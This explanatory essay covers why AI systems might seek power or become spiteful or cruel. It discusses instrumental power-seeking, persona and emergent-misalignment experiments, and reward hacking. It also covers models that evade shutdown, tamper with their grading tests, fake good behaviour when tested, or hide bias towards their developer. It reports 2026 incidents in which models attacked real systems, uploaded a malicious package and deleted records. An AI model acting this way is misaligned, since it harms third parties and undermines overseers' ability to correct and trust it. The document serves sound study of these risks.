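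Carlsmith grants much more of the argument about descendants. He thinks Hanson may exaggerate how far human values would drift without AI, but he shares the discomfort about trying to control what later generations will value, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values in advance. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad of whatever process gave it its values, even a creature that wants to maximise suffering. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad after full reflection. Aristotle might come to agree that slavery is wrong. But Hanson claims that reason had little to do with the change in values, so the Greeks would still be horrified, and this looks like a reason for more control over the future.

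In the opening essay of the series, Carlsmith warns against two ways of misreading a strange mind. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clear the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. The film-maker Werner Herzog saw in their faces only indifference and a half-bored interest in food. Carlsmith expects AIs to fit neither description. He thinks training will give them a human costume by making them look and sound human, but he objects to picturing them as empty machines.

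### The argument from usefulness

Pinker's argument refutes the view that sufficient intelligence would itself make a machine want to rule. Bostrom would agree, since Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence is nearly the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom instead bases his forecast on the usefulness of power.

One of Pinker's own examples shows how an AI could seek power solely to serve another goal. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping the water behind a dam at the right level, and it currently succeeds on 990 days in every 1,000. If it also controlled the reservoirs upstream, it would succeed on 999. Taking control of them without permission would lose it 30 good days through disruption and disputes. Over one year, the extra control gains about 3 days, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. Over fifty years, it gains about 164, far more than the 30 lost. The break-even point is a little over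 nine years.

Readers of the debate with Aaronson complained that Pinker had overlooked this reasoning, but he had already replied to it. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. In his view, they also require an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands its instructions. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that an AI that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid".

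This is a fair reply to stories in which the machine misunderstands a request. It fails against a machine that knows the engineers don't want the town flooded but has no goal that takes their wishes into account. Pinker says that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals, but the town's safety and the water level are conflicting goals only for an agent that values both. By his own principle, intelligence cannot supply the missing goal. His point about testing is stronger, because designers could catch many bad goals before handing over control. But a machine that understood the test might, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, behave well only while that served its goal.

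The critics have a stronger case when they question whether power is worth the trouble. A dam controller that cares only about the coming year leaves the reservoirs alone. So does one that aims to succeed on at least 950 days in 1,000, unless it keeps looking for extra certainty, like Bostrom's machine with its 32 paperclips. If punishment raised the expected loss from 30 good days to 200, even the fifty-year controller would stay within the law. Hanson relies on this last point, since he thinks legal punishment and social disapproval, far more than altruism, keep humans from violent revolutions. Carlsmith doubts that those incentives would still protect us once AIs held most of the hard power. A commenter on his essay defends Hanson by saying that AIs needn't form a united side, just as clever people have never banded together against everyone else. Another replies that the result could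 look much the same to us.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) thinks the idea that most goals lead to power-seeking is too vague to have predicted much. The idea also assumes that an AI must optimise, because the outcome that would probably leave no room for human control is the best possible one for an arbitrary goal. A system that settles for a good enough result may never come near that outcome.

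Both sides end the exchange with a narrower position. People who predict an AI takeover have to drop any appeal to an inborn wish to rule. Their argument requires AI systems to have long-range, open-ended goals and to be in circumstances where they can seize power with little effort or risk. Their critics have to accept that a machine with no ambition could still take control. To rule this out, they must show that AI systems will not have such goals or that firm limits will constrain them. Pinker, Zador and LeCun's appeal to evolution shows neither. Drexler describes systems that would meet this requirement, but companies may prefer to build agents that plan further ahead because such agents are more useful.

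### Telling the two motives apart

One test of whether a system wants power for its own sake is whether it stops seeking power once its goal is secure. A dam controller that wanted power only to manage the water level would stop acquiring reservoirs when more of them no longer helped. If it kept acquiring them, that would be weak evidence that it wanted power for its own sake, because it might be guarding against ever smaller risks to the water level.

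A more informative test is to offer the machine what it wants without the power. Suppose a dam's controller seeks control of the reservoirs upstream, and the engineers there credibly promise to release water whenever the dam needs it. A controller that wanted the reservoirs only as a means should accept, while one that wanted to rule would refuse or demand command of the engineers as well. Similarly, a controller that cares only about the water should hand over its job to a better system with the same goal. Researchers could also set tasks in which extra power is useless and see whether the machine still gives something up to get it, which is the same principle as in the one-sided preemptive strike game. However, a machine that recognised it was being tested could fake the result.

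A mind that seeks control as a means to other goals may also come to want it for its own sake. In a comment on Hanson's 2025 essay, Falk Lieder attributes the human taste for ice cream to a mechanism that evolved to detect progress towards something useful and now responds to a substitute. He expects any optimised mind with limited computing power to have such detectors. If gaining control helped an AI in most of its training tasks, it might learn to value control in the same way and keep seeking it when it served no purpose. Its wish to rule would then resemble ours, even though it had no primate ancestors. Training could also make an AI less inclined to seek control. Another comment on the essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs, which people have bred mostly for meekness but sometimes for aggression.

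## The view that AI inherits human motives, cruel ones included

The comparison with dog breeding leaves out that developers of language models start with an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They train a network to predict how each passage continues. A network that can convincingly continue a jealous husband's letter or a torturer's memoir must have learned something about jealousy and cruelty. Developers then train the network further to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant. Some researchers conclude that it is a fair first guess that such a system has human motives, including cruel ones.

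If this view is right, someone who expects spite from a chatbot isn't necessarily projecting, because the chatbot's training on human writing is some evidence that it shares human motives. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the writing shapes the chatbot's behavior, which researchers can test by changing a model's training data.

### Personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to reduce s-risks, has built much of its experimental work around this idea. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a language model's latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities". Traits are correlated in human writing. A character who cheats at cards is more likely than others to lie to his wife, and a network that learns to predict novels learns such correlations. The assistant that developers train afterwards is roughly a new mixture of characters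 already present in the network. Training that strengthens one trait may therefore strengthen correlated traits too, including ones that nobody trained.

The group used to focus on suffering that could result from conflict between AI systems. Its researchers now also consider systems that would want to create suffering for other reasons, and they name spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits to study. If an AI is misaligned (acts against its makers' intentions), they would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious.

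Proponents of this view open with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which briefly in 2023 threatened users, showed jealousy of a user's wife and argued belligerently about the date. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a research summary from the company that makes the Claude models, adds that the chatbot took on an alter ego named "Sydney", declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. Jilted lovers in fiction often behave this way, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no use for jealousy. The episode is good evidence that training can produce recognisably human hostility without anyone intending it, but poor evidence about motive, because a threat in a chat window looks the same whether or not anything behind it wants the user to suffer.

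Carlsmith makes a more general argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), which criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect training to produce a tangle of alien drives, much as evolution gave humans desires for things other than having offspring. Carlsmith answers that evolution could not have aimed human desires at reproductive fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. A language model, however, acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness near the start of its training. He thinks learning them early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives, though it could understand them without caring about them. The same reasoning applies to revenge and humiliation, which are just as common in human writing.

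Carlsmith adds that when AI systems have misbehaved, people could usually recognise the aim. The systems were trying to be helpful, to finish a task or perhaps to survive, or they had slipped from one familiar persona into another. He knows of no worrying case in which an AI went rogue in pursuit of a truly bizarre goal. Still, he finds it plausible that a full understanding of current systems would reveal strange motives, and he describes some published records of their reasoning as fairly creepy. His essay therefore supports human motives only as a starting guess.

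The guess that AI inherits human motives may also credit it with too much decency. The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* recommends thinking of AI agents as somewhat like people, because everyone already knows that competent people with goals can be dangerous. But it warns that AI systems lack the inborn mechanisms that sustain decent behaviour in humans, which are weaker or absent in the 5 to 10 percent of people considered sociopathic or psychopathic. If a machine lacks the inborn basis of human sympathy, however, it presumably lacks the inborn basis of human cruelty too, and whatever it has of either must come from its training.

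### Insecure code

The best-known evidence that traits occur together comes from an experiment with insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) extends a paper the team presented at the ICML conference in 2025. The team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training set consisted only of code with a security hole, without comment or warning. On new tasks, the model then wrote such code more than 80 percent of the time.

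The retrained model also changed in ways unrelated to software. When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. When a user had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a killer. The researchers asked the model eight such open questions many times, discarded incoherent answers, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the rest for harm from 0 to 100. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. The figure rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect almost disappeared in weaker models. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

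In their control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not show the same broad change, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code written for users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but it didn't show the broad change either. Because the classroom version contained identical code, the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples.

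A rough calculation shows why intent could matter so much. Suppose that, in the text a network learned from, one programmer in 100 is malicious, and that malicious programmers silently leave a security hole in 90 percent of their work while ordinary programmers do so in 5 percent. One silent hole multiplies the odds of malice by 90/5 = 18, which raises the probability from 1 percent to about 15 percent. A second hole raises it to about 77 percent and a third to about 98 percent. If the user asked for the hole, nearly any programmer would have supplied it, so the probability stays close to 1 percent. Training doesn't apply this formula, but if the network has learned such regularities, a shift towards a malicious character will reduce its errors on the silent examples and barely reduce them on the classroom ones.

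Two further results support the persona account. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, also became misaligned after learning from insecure code, so the bad character did not depend on assistant training. Betley and colleagues also cite other researchers who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

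The scoring covered harm in general, and the answers mixed domination, recklessness and crime, so these results do not isolate cruelty. Advice to hire a killer is as consistent with indifference to the husband as with sadism. A sadist in Buhler's sense has a goal, but Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

### Harmless cheating and unpopular tastes

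Later experiments produced similar changes from data that contained nothing dangerous. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. The tasks were trivial, such as writing a poem or a simple function. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. The resulting misalignment was again broad and included some cruel advice.

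A second study on the same page removed even the cheating by training GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original experiment's questions 15.9 percent of the time, roughly a third of the rate that insecure code had produced in GPT-4.1. The author varied the preferences and traced the effect to their unpopularity. This study also measured general misalignment.

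Liking ugly buildings harms nobody, so the model's link between odd taste and malice is probably not a moral insight. The study does not establish where the link comes from, but it may come from stories that give villains strange tastes, or from the human habit of suspecting people who are different. If so, the model has learned a human prejudice about who is bad and acted it out.

The persona account also suggests a remedy. Tan and colleagues (2025) placed an instruction to show the unwanted trait before each training example, then left the instruction out when they tested the model. The trait appeared much less often, and the method also reduced emergent misalignment. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so training changes the model's overall character less. The classroom version of the insecure code works the same way.

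### Questionnaires and a vector for "evil"

Only a few experiments come close to studying cruelty itself. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, March 2026) used the personality tests that psychologists give to people. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others coldly). It excludes sadism, which some psychologists add to form a "dark tetrad". *What is malevolence?* notes that most dark traits correlate positively with one another. If that correlation is also present in human writing, training a model in one dark trait could make it sadistic as well.

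Lulla and colleagues turned each item of a questionnaire into a training example. The prompt asked how the model would respond to the statement, and the answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gave the darker score. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. They trained four dark versions of each of seven base models, and four "light" versions that learned the opposite answers. They then tested all 56 versions on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training set. Machiavellian versions averaged 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, against 2.73 for the base models, while the light versions scored below the base models.

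The closest measure to sadism was the affective dissonance scale, which covers reactions such as joy at another person's pain. Lower scores are worse. Unmodified models averaged 4.64 and Machiavellian models averaged 2.39, though the Machiavellian models' scores varied a great deal from run to run. The researchers also gave the models moral dilemmas in which the harmful act was wrong both by its consequences and by ordinary moral rules. Endorsement of the harmful act rose from 22 to 54 percent.

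These results are less alarming than they sound. The models learned to give nasty answers to questionnaires, and the test for joy at others' pain was another questionnaire. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the training also limited the models' ability to follow instructions. A model that answered yes or no at random would endorse about half of the harmful acts, so the 54 percent endorsement rate could partly reflect confusion. Random answers can't explain everything, though, because they would average 3 on the affective dissonance scale, and the Machiavellian models scored well below that. The experiment shows that a model's self-description can shift from one dark trait towards something like sadism, but it doesn't show a model doing anything to make someone suffer.

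Anthropic researchers looked for traits such as "evil" inside the network. They gave an automated procedure a trait's name and description, and it generated prompts that drew out replies with and without the trait. They call the average difference in the network's internal activity between the two kinds of reply a persona vector. When they added the "evil" vector to the activity of two small open models, the models began to talk about unethical acts. The vector also became active before an evil reply appeared, so it could serve as a warning.

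Training models on wrong answers to mathematics problems also unexpectedly brought out evil replies, along with flattery and invented facts. The persona account doesn't easily explain this, since one would expect a person who gets sums wrong to be ignorant rather than wicked. Perhaps a mistake looks deliberate when the network can already solve the problem, but that is a guess.

The demonstrations cover unethical conduct in general, including fraud and theft as well as cruelty, but the method works in principle for any trait that researchers can define. They could extract one vector from replies that treat suffering as desirable in itself and another from replies that merely ignore it, then see whether training on insecure code or incorrect arithmetic strengthens the first. That would come closer to testing for inherited sadism than a single score for "evil" does.

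### Text about hostile machines

If characters in the training text shape the assistant, stories about AI should have an especially strong effect, because the assistant is an AI. Novels, films and the AI safety literature contain many machines that deceive their makers and seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of whether such writing makes models behave worse.

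They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained the first on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with menacing fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

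The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any training as assistants.

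| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra text about bad AI raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points in the scenarios it covered and had no effect in the others. A model that picked at random would score 50 percent, so even 51 percent doesn't indicate a settled preference for misbehaviour. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the drop in misaligned choices can't be attributed to the removal of hostile predictions alone. Examples of AI behaving well had the clearest effect, cutting misaligned choices by more than 30 points both in the scenarios the documents covered and in new ones.

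After the models were trained as assistants, the one trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI still did better than the ordinary model. When a prompt told both to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in later training. When they added the bad examples only near the end, some of the harm lasted. They had the resources for only one run of each version, and their models are far smaller than commercial ones.

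So projecting human motives onto machines can make the projection partly true, at least in small models. An author who gives a machine the ambition of a human conqueror may be wrong about machines at the time, but training a model on the book may make the portrayal slightly more accurate. Stories about kind machines can have the same effect, and judging by these numbers, a larger one. The test covered deception, power-seeking and similar misconduct, so it is still unknown whether stories of machines that enjoy torture would make a model crueller.

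Tice and colleagues recommend adding good examples rather than trying to remove every bad one, and they do not conclude that people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

### Playing a villain

Sceptics argue that a language model can play a cruel character without wishing anyone harm, as an actor can when playing Iago. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* draws a similar distinction between a persona and the underlying model, a predictive engine that simulates it. On this view, "Sydney" was jealous only as a fictional character is, and the network that produced the words held no grudge against anyone.

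Several details of the experiments fit this reading. The retrained models in the original paper on emergent misalignment were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. Betley and colleagues later found that misaligned answers became more common when the model had to write its reply as a string of Python code, which resembled its training data. They also trained GPT-4o only on number sequences, such as ones containing 666, that GPT-4o itself had generated when instructed to be evil. The retrained model misbehaved most when a question had the same format as the sequences. A person who wanted others to suffer would be unlikely to stop wanting it because a question was formatted differently. The reported results also don't show a model giving anything up to make someone suffer more, as a sadist would.

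The distinction between actor and part may become less clear. A commenter on the Center's essay argues that current models can no longer be described as neutral engines. Developers now train them heavily on tasks in which they act and see the results, and the commenter expects this to produce a central character with some sense of itself, though a less developed one than most people have. Such a character could have something more like motives of its own, and these might be less human, because rewards for finishing tasks would have shaped them as well as human writing. The Center accepts that its account fits training on instructions better than training on tasks with checkable answers, and that very capable AI might develop alien personas.

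### Traits that experimenters put there

Unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the questions that its retrained version failed. Experimenters deliberately created the bad behaviour with data they chose. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the coding examples were insecure, and brief further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it. By itself, this evidence shows that models can take on malicious characters, but it gives little indication of how often they will.

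Some of the triggers occur outside the laboratory. During real training runs, coding agents have learned to tamper with the tests that grade them. In *School of Reward Hacks*, learning this kind of cheating led models to other misconduct. Tice and colleagues cite later research that found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Nobody seems to have planned Bing's threats. Training that pits agents against one another could add spite by a separate route. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to investigate this in unpublished work.

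Models that nobody has tampered with also show some milder human failings. In *Value Leakage*, another study on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose that the company had influenced its answer. This looks like partiality towards its own side, which is much milder than cruelty.

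Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI cite Bing as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Likewise, a forecaster who treats one vindictive chatbot as evidence that AI learns cruelty from human writing should also consider the many assistants that were trained on much the same text and have never threatened anyone.

### The intrusions of 2026

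The most serious recent misconduct by deployed models is weak evidence that models inherit malice. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did.

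In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

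Someone at either company would have faced the same puzzle as the survivors of the destroyed city, because the damage was plain but several motives could explain it. Anthropic's investigators had an advantage because they could read the models' written reasoning and rerun the incidents with different evidence, a method similar to that of the one-sided preemptive strike game. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 did worse, as it kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

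Anthropic found that the models were reckless, continuing with a task even when this could cause harm, and that they reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that they were on the real internet. The investigators found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. Neither a sadist nor a wholly indifferent agent would have had a reason to stop on learning that the victims were real, unless the indifferent agent feared consequences or cared about permission. The conduct therefore looks most like weak concern for others that a strong interest in the task could usually override.

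Anthropic was judging its own products. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models repeatedly wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It later changed its view, concluding that it had relied too much on those statements. The company has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

The assessment is stronger evidence against inherited cruelty than against inheritance in general. People often talk themselves into believing whatever lets them finish a job, and a model could have learned this habit from them, although Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Four security exercises also can't show what the same models would do in a situation resembling a story of betrayal and revenge.

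### An enacted character with power

People who study personas reply that even if no model wants anything, a threat that an AI sends in character reaches its victim just like any other threat. The Bing chatbot of 2023 could do little except talk, but the agents of 2026 can upload software and delete records. Carlsmith similarly says that a system's overall pattern of behaviour, and whether it turns catastrophic in practice, matters more for safety than whether the machinery underneath works like a human mind. If a system in control of a prison played a sadist without a break for ten years, the prisoners would suffer just as much even if they knew it was acting.

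Much depends on the words "without a break". Suppose that a cruel plan needs ten decisions in a row to go the cruel way, and that each does so independently with a probability of 20 percent, the rate of misaligned answers that insecure code produced in GPT-4o. The chance that all ten do is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

At 50 percent, the rate for GPT-4.1, it is about 1 in 1,000. But real decisions would not be independent. A language model tends to write text consistent with what came before, including its own words, so one cruel step makes the next more likely. For a system that acts for weeks, how long a malicious persona lasts therefore matters more than how often it appears in answer to a single question.

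A role may also be easier to remove than a deep-seated wish. Anthropic reversed the unwanted changes in its small models by subtracting the persona vector after training, although this made them less capable. Adding the "evil" vector during training worked better, and the models lost little or none of their ability. The researchers compare this to a vaccine, because training no longer had to push the model's own character in that direction to fit the bad examples. Nobody can do the same to a human tyrant, but the treatment requires someone who still controls the model's training, and a model that played a villain skillfully enough would try to prevent it.

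## The view that competition can make any mind spiteful

On this view, selection among rivals can produce harmful motives without any human source, wherever hurting a competitor gives an advantage. A machine that had never read human writing could become spiteful if its training rewarded it for beating others, and so could an alien species whose ancestors competed for food or mates. Such an agent might want its rivals to fail as an end in itself, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker would harm people only as a means to making more paperclips.

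Macé and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They focus on preferences because agents generally protect their preferences from change, so spite that a system picked up in training could persist after its developers lost control of it. They say only that training might select for spite, and they aren't confident that anyone could prevent it in an AI that had already gone wrong in other ways.

### What a fight costs a spiteful agent

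A single number, *s*, can describe how spiteful an agent is. Suppose the agent tries to maximise

utility = own payoff − *s* × rival's payoff.

An agent with *s* = 0 is indifferent to its rival, and one with a negative *s* wants its rival to do well. An agent with *s* = 1 cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. Morgan and Steiglitz used the same form in 2003 and called the number the "degree of spite", according to *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024).

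Suppose each side would lose 10 in a fight. The agent counts the rival's loss as a gain of 10*s*, so it counts the fight as a net loss of 10 − 10*s*. That is 10 at *s* = 0, 5 at *s* = 0.5 and 0 at *s* = 1. If *s* is above 1, the agent would start the fight even with nothing to win.

### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce such an agent. In one, spite works as a commitment device by changing what others expect. Suppose a neighbour can seize a field worth 8, and the owner can keep it only by fighting, which costs each side 10. An indifferent owner, with *s* = 0, gives up the field because losing 8 is better than losing 10, so a neighbour who knows this will take it. An owner with *s* above 1/9 prefers to fight, because it also counts the neighbour's gain of 8 as bad and the neighbour's loss of 10 as good. A neighbour who knows this stays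 away, so the spiteful owner keeps the field without fighting and ends up richer than the indifferent one.

This works only if the neighbour can tell what the owner wants. If it can't, it seizes the field anyway, and the spiteful owner fights and loses 10, where an indifferent owner would have lost 8. Macé and colleagues cite models by Dekel and others in which selection doesn't favour preferences about other agents' payoffs when nobody can observe those preferences. An AI's rivals might learn its preferences from its record or by testing a copy of it, but an AI that could fake spite would get the same benefit without being spiteful.

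Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, so an agent that pursues it scores well in training whatever others believe. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. Macé and colleagues worry especially about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers do train language models on such games. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a training method for two-player conversational games in which the winner typically gets +1 and the loser −1.

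The formula suggests that purely zero-sum training neither favours nor removes spite. The rival's payoff is always minus the agent's own, so the utility becomes (1 + *s*) × own payoff, and agents with any *s* from 0 upwards choose the same moves. A spiteful agent and one that simply wants to win would behave differently only later, for instance when dividing a surplus with someone. A game-playing network might also never represent what its opponent wants. Macé and colleagues say that finding this in networks trained in many mixed games would weaken their case.

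An AI could also learn spite by imitating people. Some people retaliate even when it gains them nothing, and a system trained to copy them may do the same. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much their interests conflict, so an AI that learns from them could treat a shared problem as a contest. But the AI would be learning these tendencies from humans, so this possibility belongs with the argument about personas and doesn't help to show that competition can make *any* mind spiteful.

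The last route is failed generalisation, in which a useful habit turns into something worse outside the conditions that produced it. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, a policy called a grim trigger. While the threat works, no agent ever carries out the punishment, so training never penalises it for being too harsh. An agent that meets its first betrayal after deployment may then respond without limit. A wish to hurt offenders for its own sake may also be simpler to learn than a calculation of how much punishment would deter them. Macé and colleagues see a possible human parallel in religious doctrines that condemn sinners to eternal torment, a penalty far harsher than early humans could have needed to deter one another.

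### Small contests and large ones

Relative scoring favours spite when a game isn't zero-sum, but the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. Suppose an agent can either gain 1 point or make one rival lose 3, and developers score it against the average of the others in a group of *N*. Taking the point raises its relative score by 1. Harming the rival lowers the average of the other *N* − 1 agents by 3/(*N* − 1), which raises the agent's relative score by the same amount. Harm is worth 3 in a pair, 1.5 in a group of three, 1 in a group of four, and 0.1 in a group of 31. It is the better choice only when *N* is below 4.

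In effect, this scoring rule gives the agent an *s* of 1/(*N* − 1) towards each rival. The fight in which both sides lose 10 leaves the agent's relative score unchanged when there are two competitors, but lowers it by 9 when there are eleven. Spite helps the agent less in larger contests because all the other competitors also benefit from a rival's loss.

The same fraction appears in evolutionary biology. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, re-examined a claim that animals in small populations might hold "super-territories", larger than they need, to keep others out. In their model, the favoured territory size is inversely proportional to population size. But they call this behaviour selfish because the animal's own offspring face less competition. Biological spite must reduce the lifetime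 success of both the actor and the victim, and they argue that it can evolve only if animals direct the harm at individuals less related to them than those who benefit.

Biologists who use this definition therefore think spite is very rare. But the definition classifies behaviour by its consequences, and Macé and colleagues are concerned with motives. An animal might harm its neighbours because it hates them, while its offspring benefit from the harm. Biologists would call the behaviour selfish, but the animal's motive would still be spiteful, and that motive matters for predicting what the animal will do when the harm no longer benefits its offspring.

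Harming rivals can still help an agent in a large population. The benefit depends on how many agents actually compete with each other, which may be few even in a huge population. Patel and colleagues mention male fig wasps, which compete for females inside a single fig. A contest with one winner can also depend on just two agents. If only the top scorer survives and an agent is 2 points behind the leader, reducing the leader's score by 3 may win the contest when gaining 1 point would not, even if a thousand others are taking part. Harm that hits every rival at once also stays effective in a large population, since taking 3 points from each of them lowers their average by 3 however many there are.

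Some evolutionary models find further exceptions. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* models individuals that damage the environment for those who come later, whoever they are, and harm themselves by doing so. This behaviour can evolve in local groups of 50. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) found that individuals can also come to harm others at their own detriment when their behaviour and their choice of whom to interact with evolve together.

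Whether competition makes an AI spiteful depends largely on how developers compare systems. Testing two models separately and keeping the better one is a competition, but it doesn't reward spite because neither model can affect the other's score. The danger comes from training in which agents share an environment and can damage one another's results. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting agents by absolute performance, giving them some reward for helping others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They acknowledge that rivals might offer worse terms to an AI they knew was not spiteful, but they expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know enough about the AI's training.

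### Where human revenge and cruelty may come from

Humans are the only species in which researchers can study spite and sadism in detail. Of the harmful human motives, revenge is the one most likely to have come from competition. Punishing people who wrong you discourages them from doing it again. Buhler suggests that one way to make an agent punish reliably is to make it want to punish and want the punishment to hurt. He defines the second desire as sadism.

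People's behaviour fits this account fairly well. Buhler quotes a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), as do Macé and colleagues. It reports that people match a punishment to the offence more than to what would prevent another offence. In economic games, they take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. When asked why, they mention deterrence, but Jackson and colleagues suspect that they often think of this reason afterwards. If deterrence did produce the desire for revenge, the desire no longer depends on it. Macé and colleagues note that the evidence is also compatible with some other origin.

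For cruelty that isn't revenge, Buhler offers two more explanations. Public torture may occur because wanting enemies to suffer gives people an advantage in defeating and intimidating them. Everyday bullying may have helped people to dominate those closer to them. He cites Nell's (2006) argument that sadism helped humans to hunt as possible support for the first explanation. The hunting hypothesis seems weaker than the others, because a hunter only needs to kill the animal, and enjoying the chase and the kill would motivate that without any wish for the prey to suffer.

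None of these explanations directly covers someone who kidnaps strangers and tortures them in secret, because secret torture deters and intimidates nobody. Buhler thinks such rare cases could come from motives that now operate far outside the conditions they evolved in. He accepts that sadism need not have been selected for, but he would be surprised if it were random variation, since weak forms of it appear in almost everybody. All of these accounts are easy to invent and hard to test, because each starts from known behaviour and proposes an advantage it might once have brought.

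If sadism came from punishing cheats, any social species that keeps track of favours, including an alien one, might develop it, but if it came from hunting, a species descended from grazers might never have had it.

If competition easily produced sadism, other social animals should show it too. Buhler doubts that they do, because an animal would first have to understand that its victim was suffering. A commenter on his essay suggests sea lions, which bite the fins off fish, throw them about until they stop thrashing and then fetch another, and chimpanzees, which sometimes tear at the loser's face and genitals after a fight. But the sea lions may just prefer toys that move, and the chimpanzees may be making sure that a rival never returns. Buhler wouldn't be surprised if some emotionally intelligent mammals were sadistic, but he thinks it would be very hard to prove.

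Spite is easier to test for, because researchers can observe when an animal takes something away from another. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares two such experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. The capuchin monkeys' behavior looks like spite, because they did it whenever the partner had more, no matter how the partner got it.

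### Selection for cooperation

Competition also selects for cooperation, and often more strongly. Animals can spread their genes by helping relatives, and can benefit from helping others who will return the favour or spread word of it. In the earlier calculation, if the victim can hit back for the same 3 points, the attacker's relative score changes by 3/(*N* − 1) − 3. This is zero in a pair and negative in any larger group, so taking the honest point is better at every group size.

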